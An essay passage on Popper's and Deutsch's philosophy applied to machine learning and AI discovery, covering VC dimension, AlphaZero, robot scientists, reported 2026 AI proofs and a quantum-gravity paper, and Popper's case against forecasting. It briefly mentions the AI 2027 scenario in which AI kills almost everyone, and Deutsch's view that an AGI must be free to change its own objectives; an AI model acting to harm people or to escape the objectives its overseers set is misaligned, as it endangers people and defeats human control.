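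- Popper's dimension is the largest number of points that can never refute the theory, wherever they lie. Two distinct points never can, but three can if they lie in a row with the labels plus, minus, plus. Popper's dimension is therefore 2.

A lower number means that fewer observations could be enough to refute the theory. The two measures differ because one good arrangement of points is enough to raise the VC dimension, even when a single bad arrangement limits Popper's. The gap grows with the number of measurements per point. If each point represents a person's weight, height and waist size, and a plane has to separate women from men, the VC dimension is 4 but Popper's is still 2.

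If the VC dimension is finite and a line separates a large sample well, one can use Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory to calculate how accurate the line will probably be on new cases. Popper's theory provides no such guarantee. But Vapnik and Chervonenkis's guarantee holds only if the new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. Hume said nobody could prove this kind of uniformity, so the guarantee does not solve his problem of induction.

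The VC dimension also shows that Popper was wrong to think that a family of curves with few adjustable numbers is easy to refute. He counted sine waves as simple, but a sine wave with only one adjustable number, its frequency, can fit every labelling of any number of suitably placed points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Corfield and his co-authors suggest that Popper was interested in a different kind of learning. A learning program usually takes the examples it is given, whereas Popper's scientist looks for examples that could refute her theory. Suppose her theory is that a plane can separate men from women by weight, height and waist size. She has measured a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. She would then look for a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist, because the man's measurements would lie on a straight line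 between the two women's, and no plane could separate him from them. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, also explain the difference by contrasting active falsification with passive learning.

Corfield and colleagues think that Popper still needed something like the VC guarantee. People trust astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse, but he could not say how much they should. The guarantee concerns a theory's accuracy, not the probability that it is true, so they suggest he might have accepted it. However, the guarantee is of little use for today's large networks. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could learn random labels for a large set of photographs, so their VC dimension is enormous. When trained on real labels, the same kinds of network did well on new photographs,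 and the VC dimension cannot explain why.

### Fitting examples and discovering things

Ben Chugg, Masrani's co-host, objects that neural networks only approximate functions. A function assigns an output to each input, as the taxi formula assigns a fare to each distance. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as anyone likes. They have not proved that training will find the right weights, or that the network will be accurate outside that range. A network that predicts every fare correctly may still contain no explanation of why the city charges those fares.

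This is a good reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions, but it does not show that networks cannot explain things. If the brain is a computer, as Deutsch holds, what a person says and does is also a function of her past experience and the state of her brain. A network that closely approximated that function would produce explanations when she did. It is harder to say whether training on existing explanations can lead to new ones.

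Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, using rewards), argued in June 2026 that imitating examples is not enough for discovery. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks a system must produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. A model trained only to imitate can produce something new by chance, but it cannot evaluate the result, so the novelty "flickers away and is lost".

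Sutton's three steps are nearly the same as Campbell's. Nielson and Elton find variation and selection in the training of a network, where the program keeps the weights that best reproduce the examples, but Sutton wants the finished system to test its own new ideas. The test can come from a game, from running a program, or from a proof checker, as in the mathematical proofs of 2026. Sutton says that AlphaGo and the programming agent Claude Code are capable of "true creativity and true discovery" because they have such tests.

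His criticism therefore applies to pure imitators and not to language models that also learn from rewards or use tools to check their work. It leaves open what happens when no reliable test exists, as with a new interpretation of a poem or a new idea of a good society. Deutsch disagrees with him about rewards and thinks external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, because it has to be free to change its objectives.

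### Whose knowledge is it?

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* credits AlphaGo's knowledge to its programmers. In chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch raised a similar doubt about robots that learn to walk by artificial evolution. The engineers choose the robot's parts and the instructions that can vary, so they may have supplied most of the knowledge before evolution starts.

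AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. None of its programmers could play at that level, but this does not settle whether AlphaGo created knowledge, because calculators also give answers that their makers don't know, and nobody says that calculators create knowledge.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, is a harder case for Popperians. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, whereas AlphaGo had also trained on human games. The same method mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so the programmers could hardly have built chess strategy into it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later identified unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero's chess and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions, so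 they had learned something about chess that AlphaZero's programmers had not known.

Mathematicians create knowledge when they prove theorems, even though the axioms of arithmetic already imply them. For the same reason, a Popperian cannot deny that AlphaZero created knowledge just because the rules of chess already imply which moves are best. Deutsch gives a better argument in his account of chess engines, where he says that every improvement has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines that lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could decide to play for an interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play. AlphaZero could do none of these things, which shows that it is not an AGI but does not show that its programmers discovered its strategies.

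The robot scientists Adam and Eve studied nature, where the answers do not follow from rules that people have written down. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemistry, but not which genes coded for them. Adam proposed a gene for an enzyme, predicted how yeast without that gene would grow on different nutrients, and then grew the yeast to test the prediction. Ross King's team, which built Adam, later confirmed several of its conclusions by hand. Eve looks for possible drugs and helped show that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

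Adam's work fits Popper's scheme in how it eliminated errors, but people gave it a model of yeast chemistry and decided that every hypothesis would link a gene to an enzyme. If the model had been wrong in a way that no such link could fix, Adam could not have replaced it, just as the taxi program could not introduce a fixed charge. Adam still discovered facts about yeast that its builders did not know, so it is fairest to say that they created the method and the range of possible answers, and Adam discovered which answers were right.

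### Open-endedness

Adam could answer many questions of one kind, but Popper's scheme ends with a new problem, which may be of a kind nobody has met before. Researchers call a system open-ended if it produces new and interesting things without limit. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley argues that fixed objectives often prevent this, because the steps that lead to a discovery may not look like progress towards it.

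Stanley and Joel Lehman tested the idea in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the robots tended to end up in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out. This rose to 39 of 40 runs when they selected robots for finishing somewhere new. Deutsch similarly writes that objectives are ideas, which a thinker creates and improves during the search.

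Searching for novelty works well in a maze because there are only so many places to go. In a larger world, a program could go on finding new but worthless things forever, so it needs a sense of what is interesting. Stanley and others have tried using language models as judges, since these have learned from what people write about. A Popperian would say that the judgement then comes from people. But human scientists also learn from other people what is worth studying, so getting a sense of what is interesting from people would be a serious limit only if the program could never revise it.

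When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity would count as an AGI, Deutsch said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. On that view, solving even a very difficult problem is a poor test of general intelligence if somebody else chose the problem.

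### Can knowledge creation be bounded?

A bounded knowledge creator would find correct answers that nobody had known or built into it, but only to kinds of problems that people had fixed in advance. AlphaZero and Adam fit this description. So does biological evolution, except that nobody set its problems. Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge within a limited range, so on his own account, some of his followers are wrong to claim that anything able to create some knowledge can create any knowledge.

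Deutsch's all-or-nothing view is about explanations, so he can accept AlphaZero as a bounded creator of another kind of knowledge and still deny that it is a step towards a mind. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch held that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", much as adding symbols to Roman numerals did not bring anyone closer to the ten digits.

Adam is a harder case for Deutsch, because "yeast without this gene cannot make this enzyme, so it grows slowly" is a small explanation. Deutsch could say that biologists supplied the explanation when they wrote the model, and that Adam only filled in a blank. That is plausible, but much ordinary science also consists of filling in blanks. A machine that posed new problems in chemistry and explained them in terms nobody had given it, yet could never learn to do the same in history, would be much harder for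 him to accommodate. He would have to deny that its chemistry was explanatory, or give up the assumption that there is no intermediate between an ordinary program and a universal explainer.

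## What AI discoveries since 2025 show about machine creativity

Deutsch has rarely said what a machine would have to do to convince him it was an AGI, but he has accepted one test in public. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him to name his favourite book. Altman chose Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Döpfner surprised him with a live link to Deutsch in Oxford.

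Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. GPT-8 could also tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one. But it "still just looked like a language model output", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. Altman asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

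The story behind a discovery matters as much as the solution. Deutsch thinks we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", as The Decoder reports, and that the important part of the story is how they chose what to work on. Einstein, for example, spent years on gravity because Newton's theory conflicted with his own theory of relativity, although Max Planck advised him not to try.

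Windows Central objects that a machine could solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects. Deutsch would disagree, because he thinks anything that can create one such explanation can create them all. A more serious problem is that a language model can write a plausible story about motives it never had. Historians can check Einstein's recollections against his letters and notebooks, and a machine's story would need a similar check against records of its work.

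### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point away from the edges has four neighbours one step away. If the unit is five steps instead, each has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so points three steps away in one direction and four in the other also qualify. Larger grids allow distances that occur even more often. Erdős thought the number of pairs could not exceed about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant.

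The model showed that it can, using what OpenAI called unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". OpenAI chose his comment for its announcement, so it is not a neutral sample of opinion, but he is an expert in the field the ideas came from.

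In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made it a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000 to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must always stay smooth. The proof shows that such a flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe a heated dispute over how much credit human mathematicians deserved. The astrophysicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the machines the problem and the history of earlier work on it. He says the same of more than 300 other results that OpenAI released in early October.

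Later that month OpenAI released an AI proof of half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relied on. The other half of the problem, which concerns the smallest mass a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November.

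The most famous result concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual formula for estimating them gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and that this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis.

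*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted four pages on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They had worked on it for about six weeks. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in some 175,000 files, with no ordinary paper to explain it, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The organisations responsible for Lean certified the proof the next day. Yates writes that the checks confirmed both that the code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof follows logically. On 25 November Luke Sernau and collaborators released a version of about 76,000 lines, which has also passed independent checks.

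Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Neuroskeptic (2026) notes in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Anthropic has not published the full logs. But Neuroskeptic also reports that other AI agents have since produced serious proofs with no human input, so there is little doubt about what the machines can do, even though Alpöge's share is uncertain.

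Earlier in November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. Lean checked this proof too. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, wrote on his blog that human experts had also read and understood the proof.

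GeekRadar reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on the 4th of that month. Topologists had long asked whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which every continuous match with the ordinary sphere has something like a crease. The proof assistant Lean checked the main result.

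### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

None of these results is the one in Altman's test, but a 25 November paper by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist and OpenAI researcher, seemed to come close. VentureBeat called his proposal a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity".

Physicists usually treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, but applying quantum theory to the ripples gives infinite answers that they cannot remove. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) starts instead with a finite region of empty spacetime bounded by two cones of light rays, and builds a quantum theory from data on the cones. He argues that this theory gives finite answers, and that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. He also derives a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's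 equations at low energies.

In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping develop several of the calculations and proofs. His exchanges with the model lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

The physicist Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, a day after the paper appeared, that it "doesn’t even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". General relativity gives the same physics however people label the points of spacetime. Oppenheim writes that the paper imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check how the paper dealt with each. Of the 21 they listed, they found that the paper solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and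 did not mention seven. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of their work, but he knows the field well and was confident of the overall verdict.

A more technical criticism followed on 29 November. The argument for a finite number of states uses a "clock" that measures how long a light ray takes, on a suitable scale, to reach the edge of the region. Gravitational waves delay the ray, so limiting the clock reading also limits how much radiation the region can contain. *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026) shows that in a simplified version of the theory, this limit leaves no states at all. The uncertainty principle makes fluctuations grow over shorter stretches of the ray, until even the lowest possible reading exceeds any limit. The full theory might escape this, but nobody has shown that it does. Mogni also finds that the step from a limited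 region to a finite number of states depends on a sum that stays finite only if the number of states is already finite, so that step needs independent support.

Chandrasekaran acknowledges that he has not fully proved that the clock behaves as the argument requires, and that he does not know whether equally reasonable versions of the theory would make the same predictions. He leaves for future work a calculation of how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other, which he calls an important test. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physicist who discussed the paper with Claude also concludes that important issues remain before anyone can claim success.

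The paper therefore does not meet the first condition of Altman's test, that the machine really solves the problem. Even if physicists eventually accept the theory, the paper would not meet the condition that the machine chooses the problem, since Astra was helping a physicist with his own research programme. Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on the paper or any of the proofs.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

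The checks have settled that the Riemann proof is correct, so the dispute is over its value. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. Someone who follows a proof has her own reason to believe the theorem, whereas a reader who knows only that Lean accepted 17 million lines has to trust the software and the people who ran it. On this view, Alpöge and Claude established that the hypothesis is true without giving mathematicians what they want from a proof.

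A proof can be checked without being understood. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can confirm this for every n by checking that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². It is true because adding an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots along two sides of an n by n square of dots makes the next larger square. The equation describes this same step, so the checked proof already contained the explanation for anyone who could recognise it. Claude's proof may contain many such explanations that nobody has extracted yet.

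Deutsch also puts explanation first, so he could agree with much of what De Toffoli and Duede say, but Popper would have found that harder. In *Objective Knowledge* he imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms which nobody opens for centuries. He held that the books still contain knowledge, because somebody could read, use and criticise them. By that standard, the 17 million lines were already knowledge when Alpöge released them.

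Mathematicians disagree about how much a lack of understanding matters. The open letter that Frank quotes says that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for gaining insight, and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

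The open letter and Juhász both value understanding, but they differ on whether answers from machines will help people gain it. The history of the four-colour theorem suggests that an opaque proof can be useful and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, with a computer checking nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem and understand the strategy, which reduces infinitely many maps to a finite list, but they kept looking for a proof they could check by hand.

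Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody also has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means. If people stop making such judgements, they will not know for certain which theorem a machine has proved. People did this carefully for the Riemann hypothesis. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately announced proofs of another famous conjecture, about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said in its paper that the match between the formal statement and its intended meaning "was judged only by AI readers".

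### Seventeen million lines and human understanding

In July, Fortune (2026) reported an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, and wrote that machines were "reaching places where the human mind can’t follow". If that is literally true, Deutsch is wrong to say that people can understand any explanation. The Riemann proof is a good test of his claim because its length is known.

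A mathematician who read one line of Lean every ten seconds for eight hours every day would take about 16 years to read the original proof, and by the end she would have forgotten most of it. The version released on 25 November would take her 26 days. It is about 220 times shorter, so nearly all the length of the original was unnecessary. VentureBeat reports that readable accounts of the proof are beginning to appear, and experts have already understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

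This is what Deutsch would expect. Each line of a Lean proof is a small logical step, and people who cannot hold millions of them in mind can look for ideas that make most of them routine. But this may not always work. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no computer can decide this for every statement, so some short theorems must have only enormously long proofs.

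Deutsch has a partial answer. Gödel showed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of logic can make some proofs drastically shorter. Finding the right system would then be an act of explanation. But some theorems have only long proofs in the stronger system too, and nobody knows whether these include the theorems people care about. If a very long proof resisted every attempt to shorten it for decades, that would count against the practical importance of Deutsch's claim but would not refute the claim.

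People may also come to depend on machines to explain what machines have found. Physics World reports that a speaker at a mathematics forum wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if mathematicians had to become "priests to oracles". That dependence would end once mathematicians could adapt the proof's methods to another problem without asking an AI.

### Guessing and checking

A Popperian can describe the search for a proof as conjecture and criticism. The model guesses a step, and Lean rejects it if it does not follow. According to Neuroskeptic, this helps so much because a system can try all kinds of approaches without the risk of accepting a false one, and can use smaller results that have passed the test to reach larger ones. Only the successful ideas appear in the published proof, but there must have been a vast number of failures.

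On this reading, the machine has half of Popper's method. Lean provides strict criticism, but only of whether each step is valid. It cannot show that a result is pointless or that a different definition would make the whole subject clearer. Frank goes further and compares mathematics to chess. He argues that because both have formal rules, machines that are good at applying rules were always likely to master them.

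However, the rules of logic determine only which steps are allowed. At every point there are far too many for any computer to try them all, and almost all of them lead nowhere. The model that refuted Erdős had to connect a question about points on a plane with a distant part of number theory, and no rule specified that connection. Mathematicians admire people who can make such connections, whatever that ability is called. The criticism was mechanical, but the guesses were good, and Deutsch considers making good guesses the most mysterious part of Popper's method.

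Frank's argument is more convincing for the rest of science, where ideas have to be tested against nature. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra's work in mathematics and in quantum gravity supports him. Oppenheim writes that physics has nothing like Lean and will keep producing false alarms until physicists find other ways to filter out bad papers. He suggests some quick checks, such as whether a theory reduces to general relativity in the right circumstances. A single disputed paper is weak evidence, and human physicists had also failed to solve quantum gravity for most of a century. But the contrast fits Sutton's view that a system discovers things only when it can test its own ideas.

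Astra has done better on a problem between the two fields. Physicists want to put the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, on a grid so that computers can handle it, but one feature of the theory had blocked this for decades. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for a step towards this goal and that Astra led the detailed proof, parts of which they also wrote in Lean. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". A person chose the problem and the approach, and the machine worked mostly on the part that a computer could check.

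### Who asks the questions

A few days after the Riemann announcement, a researcher told Häggström at a party that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He also argues that AI could not have met the new standard yet, because a problem becomes famous over many years, as mathematicians work on it and fail, and the best models have been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

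Häggström is right that nobody should expect a machine to have posed a legendary problem by now. His complaint also applies to sceptics who had denied that machines could do the mathematics at all. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It listed an unsuccessful attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis among that summer's results, and the successful attempt came about three months later.

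But the charge of moving the goalposts does not fit Deutsch. He argued in 2012 that a mind has to find its own problems, and he repeated this to Altman eight months before the Erdős result.

A fairer standard than fame would be whether a machine can raise new questions that mathematicians find worth their time. Riemann came upon his hypothesis while looking for a formula that counts the primes. He noticed a pattern that would help, and wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Popper's account of knowledge predicts this, since it holds that trying to solve one problem produces new ones.

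Machines already do something like choosing their own problems on a small scale. A system trying to prove a theorem decides which smaller results to attempt along the way, and a long proof may contain thousands of them. No person set these problems, but each serves a goal that a person chose, and the system has no evident reason to return to an interesting one afterwards.

In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). His colleague Noam Brown has been more cautious, saying in remarks quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge that Astra "isn’t building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting new conjectures. Brown has an incentive to praise his company's product, so his remarks are good evidence that Astra was doing neither when he spoke.

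In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri describes the gap by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Analytic intelligence solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, and he thinks the best models now have so much of it that people have run out of ways to test them. Synthetic intelligence creates new concepts that are general and worth having in their own right. Évariste Galois did this around 1830, when he developed the idea of a group to find out which equations have solutions that can be written with ordinary arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians and physicists now use groups wherever there is symmetry, which is an example of what Deutsch calls reach. It may take years to find out whether anything in the 17 million lines is as useful elsewhere.

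### How the Popperian claims have fared

Neither OpenAI's programmers nor anyone else knew how to construct an exotic four-dimensional sphere before OpenAI's model did it. This refutes the claim, held by some of Deutsch's followers, that the knowledge in an AI comes entirely from its programmers. The model had learned from mathematicians' writings, but so had Wiles, and nobody credits those mathematicians with proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The popular claim that language models can only remix what people have already written fails for the same reason, unless "remix" includes proving new theorems by combining old ideas in new ways, which is also how most human mathematics is done.

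The all-or-nothing view of creativity has become harder to defend. The robot scientist Adam could only link genes to enzymes, so Deutsch could dismiss it as filling in blanks. Today's systems have found new results in geometry, number theory, topology and the theory of fluids, and one general-purpose model has contributed to both mathematics and physics. Either these systems are universal explainers, in which case Deutsch was wrong about what it would take to build one, or they seem to be something between ordinary programs and people, which he assumed did not exist. Mathematicians have already found explanations in at least one of the proofs, which weakens the possible reply that proving theorems is not explaining.

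Other Popperian claims have survived. People had posed all the famous problems that machines solved in 2026, and no machine is known to have chosen a deep problem for its own reasons and then told the story of solving it. Nor has anyone produced an explanation that experts have tried hard to understand and could not. Popper's emphasis on criticism looks better supported than it did, because machines have made their greatest discoveries where criticism is fastest and most reliable. A Bayesian can also explain this, since any search needs a way to check whether it has succeeded.

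Deutsch's best-known claim about the subject, that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, was too vague for these results to test. In "Creative Blocks" he did not say that a program trained towards a fixed objective could never prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof does not contradict him. But by Popper's standard, a theory that rules out so little has little content. Deutsch's claim would have had more if he had named a discovery that such programs would never make.

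The Berlin test is more precise, though it doesn't specify how much of the story has to be the machine's own. Companies mostly give their models famous problems because solving them makes a clear demonstration, so the lack of problems chosen by machines partly reflects what people have asked for. Researchers could let a model choose its own questions for a year, then ask mathematicians to judge them alongside questions from people without knowing which were which. Deutsch might object that the model was still following an instruction to choose, but he would then have to explain how it differs from a doctoral student whose supervisor tells her to find a topic.

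## Whether the growth of knowledge can be forecast

Any forecast that machines will far surpass humans by some date is partly a forecast about discoveries, because nobody yet knows how to build such machines. Popper thought that people cannot know in advance what they will discover. If he was right, better data will not make these forecasts reliable. His followers have used his argument against predictions of superintelligence in general.

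### Popper's argument against historical prediction

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history. His main example was Marxism, which held that capitalism would suffer worse and worse crises until socialism replaced it. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he claimed in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that such predictions are impossible. The core of the argument has three steps:

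1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first step. Popper briefly defended the second by arguing that if knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow, because anyone who could state a future theory now would already have it.

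*Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that Popper accepted this was not a logical proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere. He published it in *The Open Universe* (1982), concluding that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. Suppose a machine will finish a long calculation on Friday, and on Monday it is asked what the result will be. If there is no shortcut, it can answer only by doing the calculation. If it finishes on Monday, it has obtained the result early rather than predicted it, and if it finishes on Friday, the prediction comes too late. Popper extended the argument to whole societies of scientists who exchange results.

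The proof applies only to predictors that try to predict themselves. A teacher can predict what her class will know about fractions by the summer because she already knows it. Similarly, a mind that thought much faster than we do could predict some of our discoveries by making them first, although it could not predict its own.

Popper rejected historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect them, and he accepted conditional predictions, such as that a shortage will raise prices. He also distinguished laws of nature from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "contingent trends". Anyone who forecasts AI by extending a line on a graph is relying on such a trend. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so population growth, for example, can continue for centuries and then stop within a decade.

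### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch turned Popper's argument into a distinction between prediction and prophecy. As Barnum summarises it, prediction draws rationally on present knowledge, while prophecy comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. Zender gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Deutsch goes further than Popper by ruling out predictions of probability too. He writes that no good explanation "can predict the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make a significant difference.

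In his interview with Walker, Deutsch imagined somebody in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could supply power. Even a forecaster who somehow learned about nuclear power would have wrongly concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

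But a cruder forecast made in 1900, that people would go on burning fossil fuels, would have held for a century. In 2000 the world still got more than three-quarters of its energy from coal, oil and gas. Deutsch could call that luck, since different attitudes to nuclear power might have made the forecast false. Still, it shows that a forecast can hold despite a major discovery, here nuclear power, that the forecaster never imagined.

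Deutsch accepts some forecasts that new knowledge could upset. He pointed out to Walker that people might choose to move Mars, which would spoil astronomers' predictions of its orbit. We can rely on those predictions anyway, because we can explain why moving Mars would take an extreme change in human circumstances. For Deutsch, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation. He applied this rule to his own work when Walker mentioned a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch said that if he had written that it would happen within a given number of years, it was a prophecy and a mistake.

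Another of Deutsch's examples is harder to reconcile with his strict rule. He praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, by the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. New political ideas affected when and how it fell, so by Deutsch's rule nobody could have given even a probability of its collapse. His praise makes sense only if an explanation of a system's weaknesses can stay correct whatever new ideas people have later. But then AI forecasters can make the same claim about their own explanations, and the question becomes how good those explanations are.

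### The case against AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and create superhuman AI in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, covers two of the trends behind the dates: the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

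Brett Hall has criticised Kokotajlo's scenario in a long series of videos. An admirer of the series, summarising Hall's case, uses Popper's argument to conclude that nobody can extrapolate the growth of knowledge from current trends. Kokotajlo's side cannot answer this by saying that only the dates might be wrong, because it would still be assuming that the necessary discoveries will come.

The argument is right that nobody can predict the content of a discovery before anyone has had the idea. The breakthroughs in *AI 2027*, for example, are based on ideas that researchers had already published, such as letting a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. However, people often forecast that new ideas will come without knowing what they will be. A patent office estimates how many applications it will receive next year so that it can hire enough examiners, and it can do this without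 foreseeing any of the inventions.

Bayesians often use the example of a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An ordinary player cannot predict his moves, or she would play as well as he does, but she can predict that he will win. One Popperian reply is that the prediction works because people understand chess and know what Kasparov can do. They know much less about how anyone would create a superintelligence. That is a good reason to be less confident in forecasts about superintelligence than in the one about Kasparov, but it does not make them impossible in principle.

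The argument also undermines predictions made by those who use it. Hall's admirer predicts that AI will automate narrow tasks, will not cause long-term unemployment, and will not become creative until somebody makes a breakthrough in understanding minds. These are forecasts about what people will and won't discover. Deutsch thought in 2012 that researchers might be missing only one idea. If new ideas can't be foreseen, we can't rule out that this one will arrive next year.

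### A debate about the probability of doom

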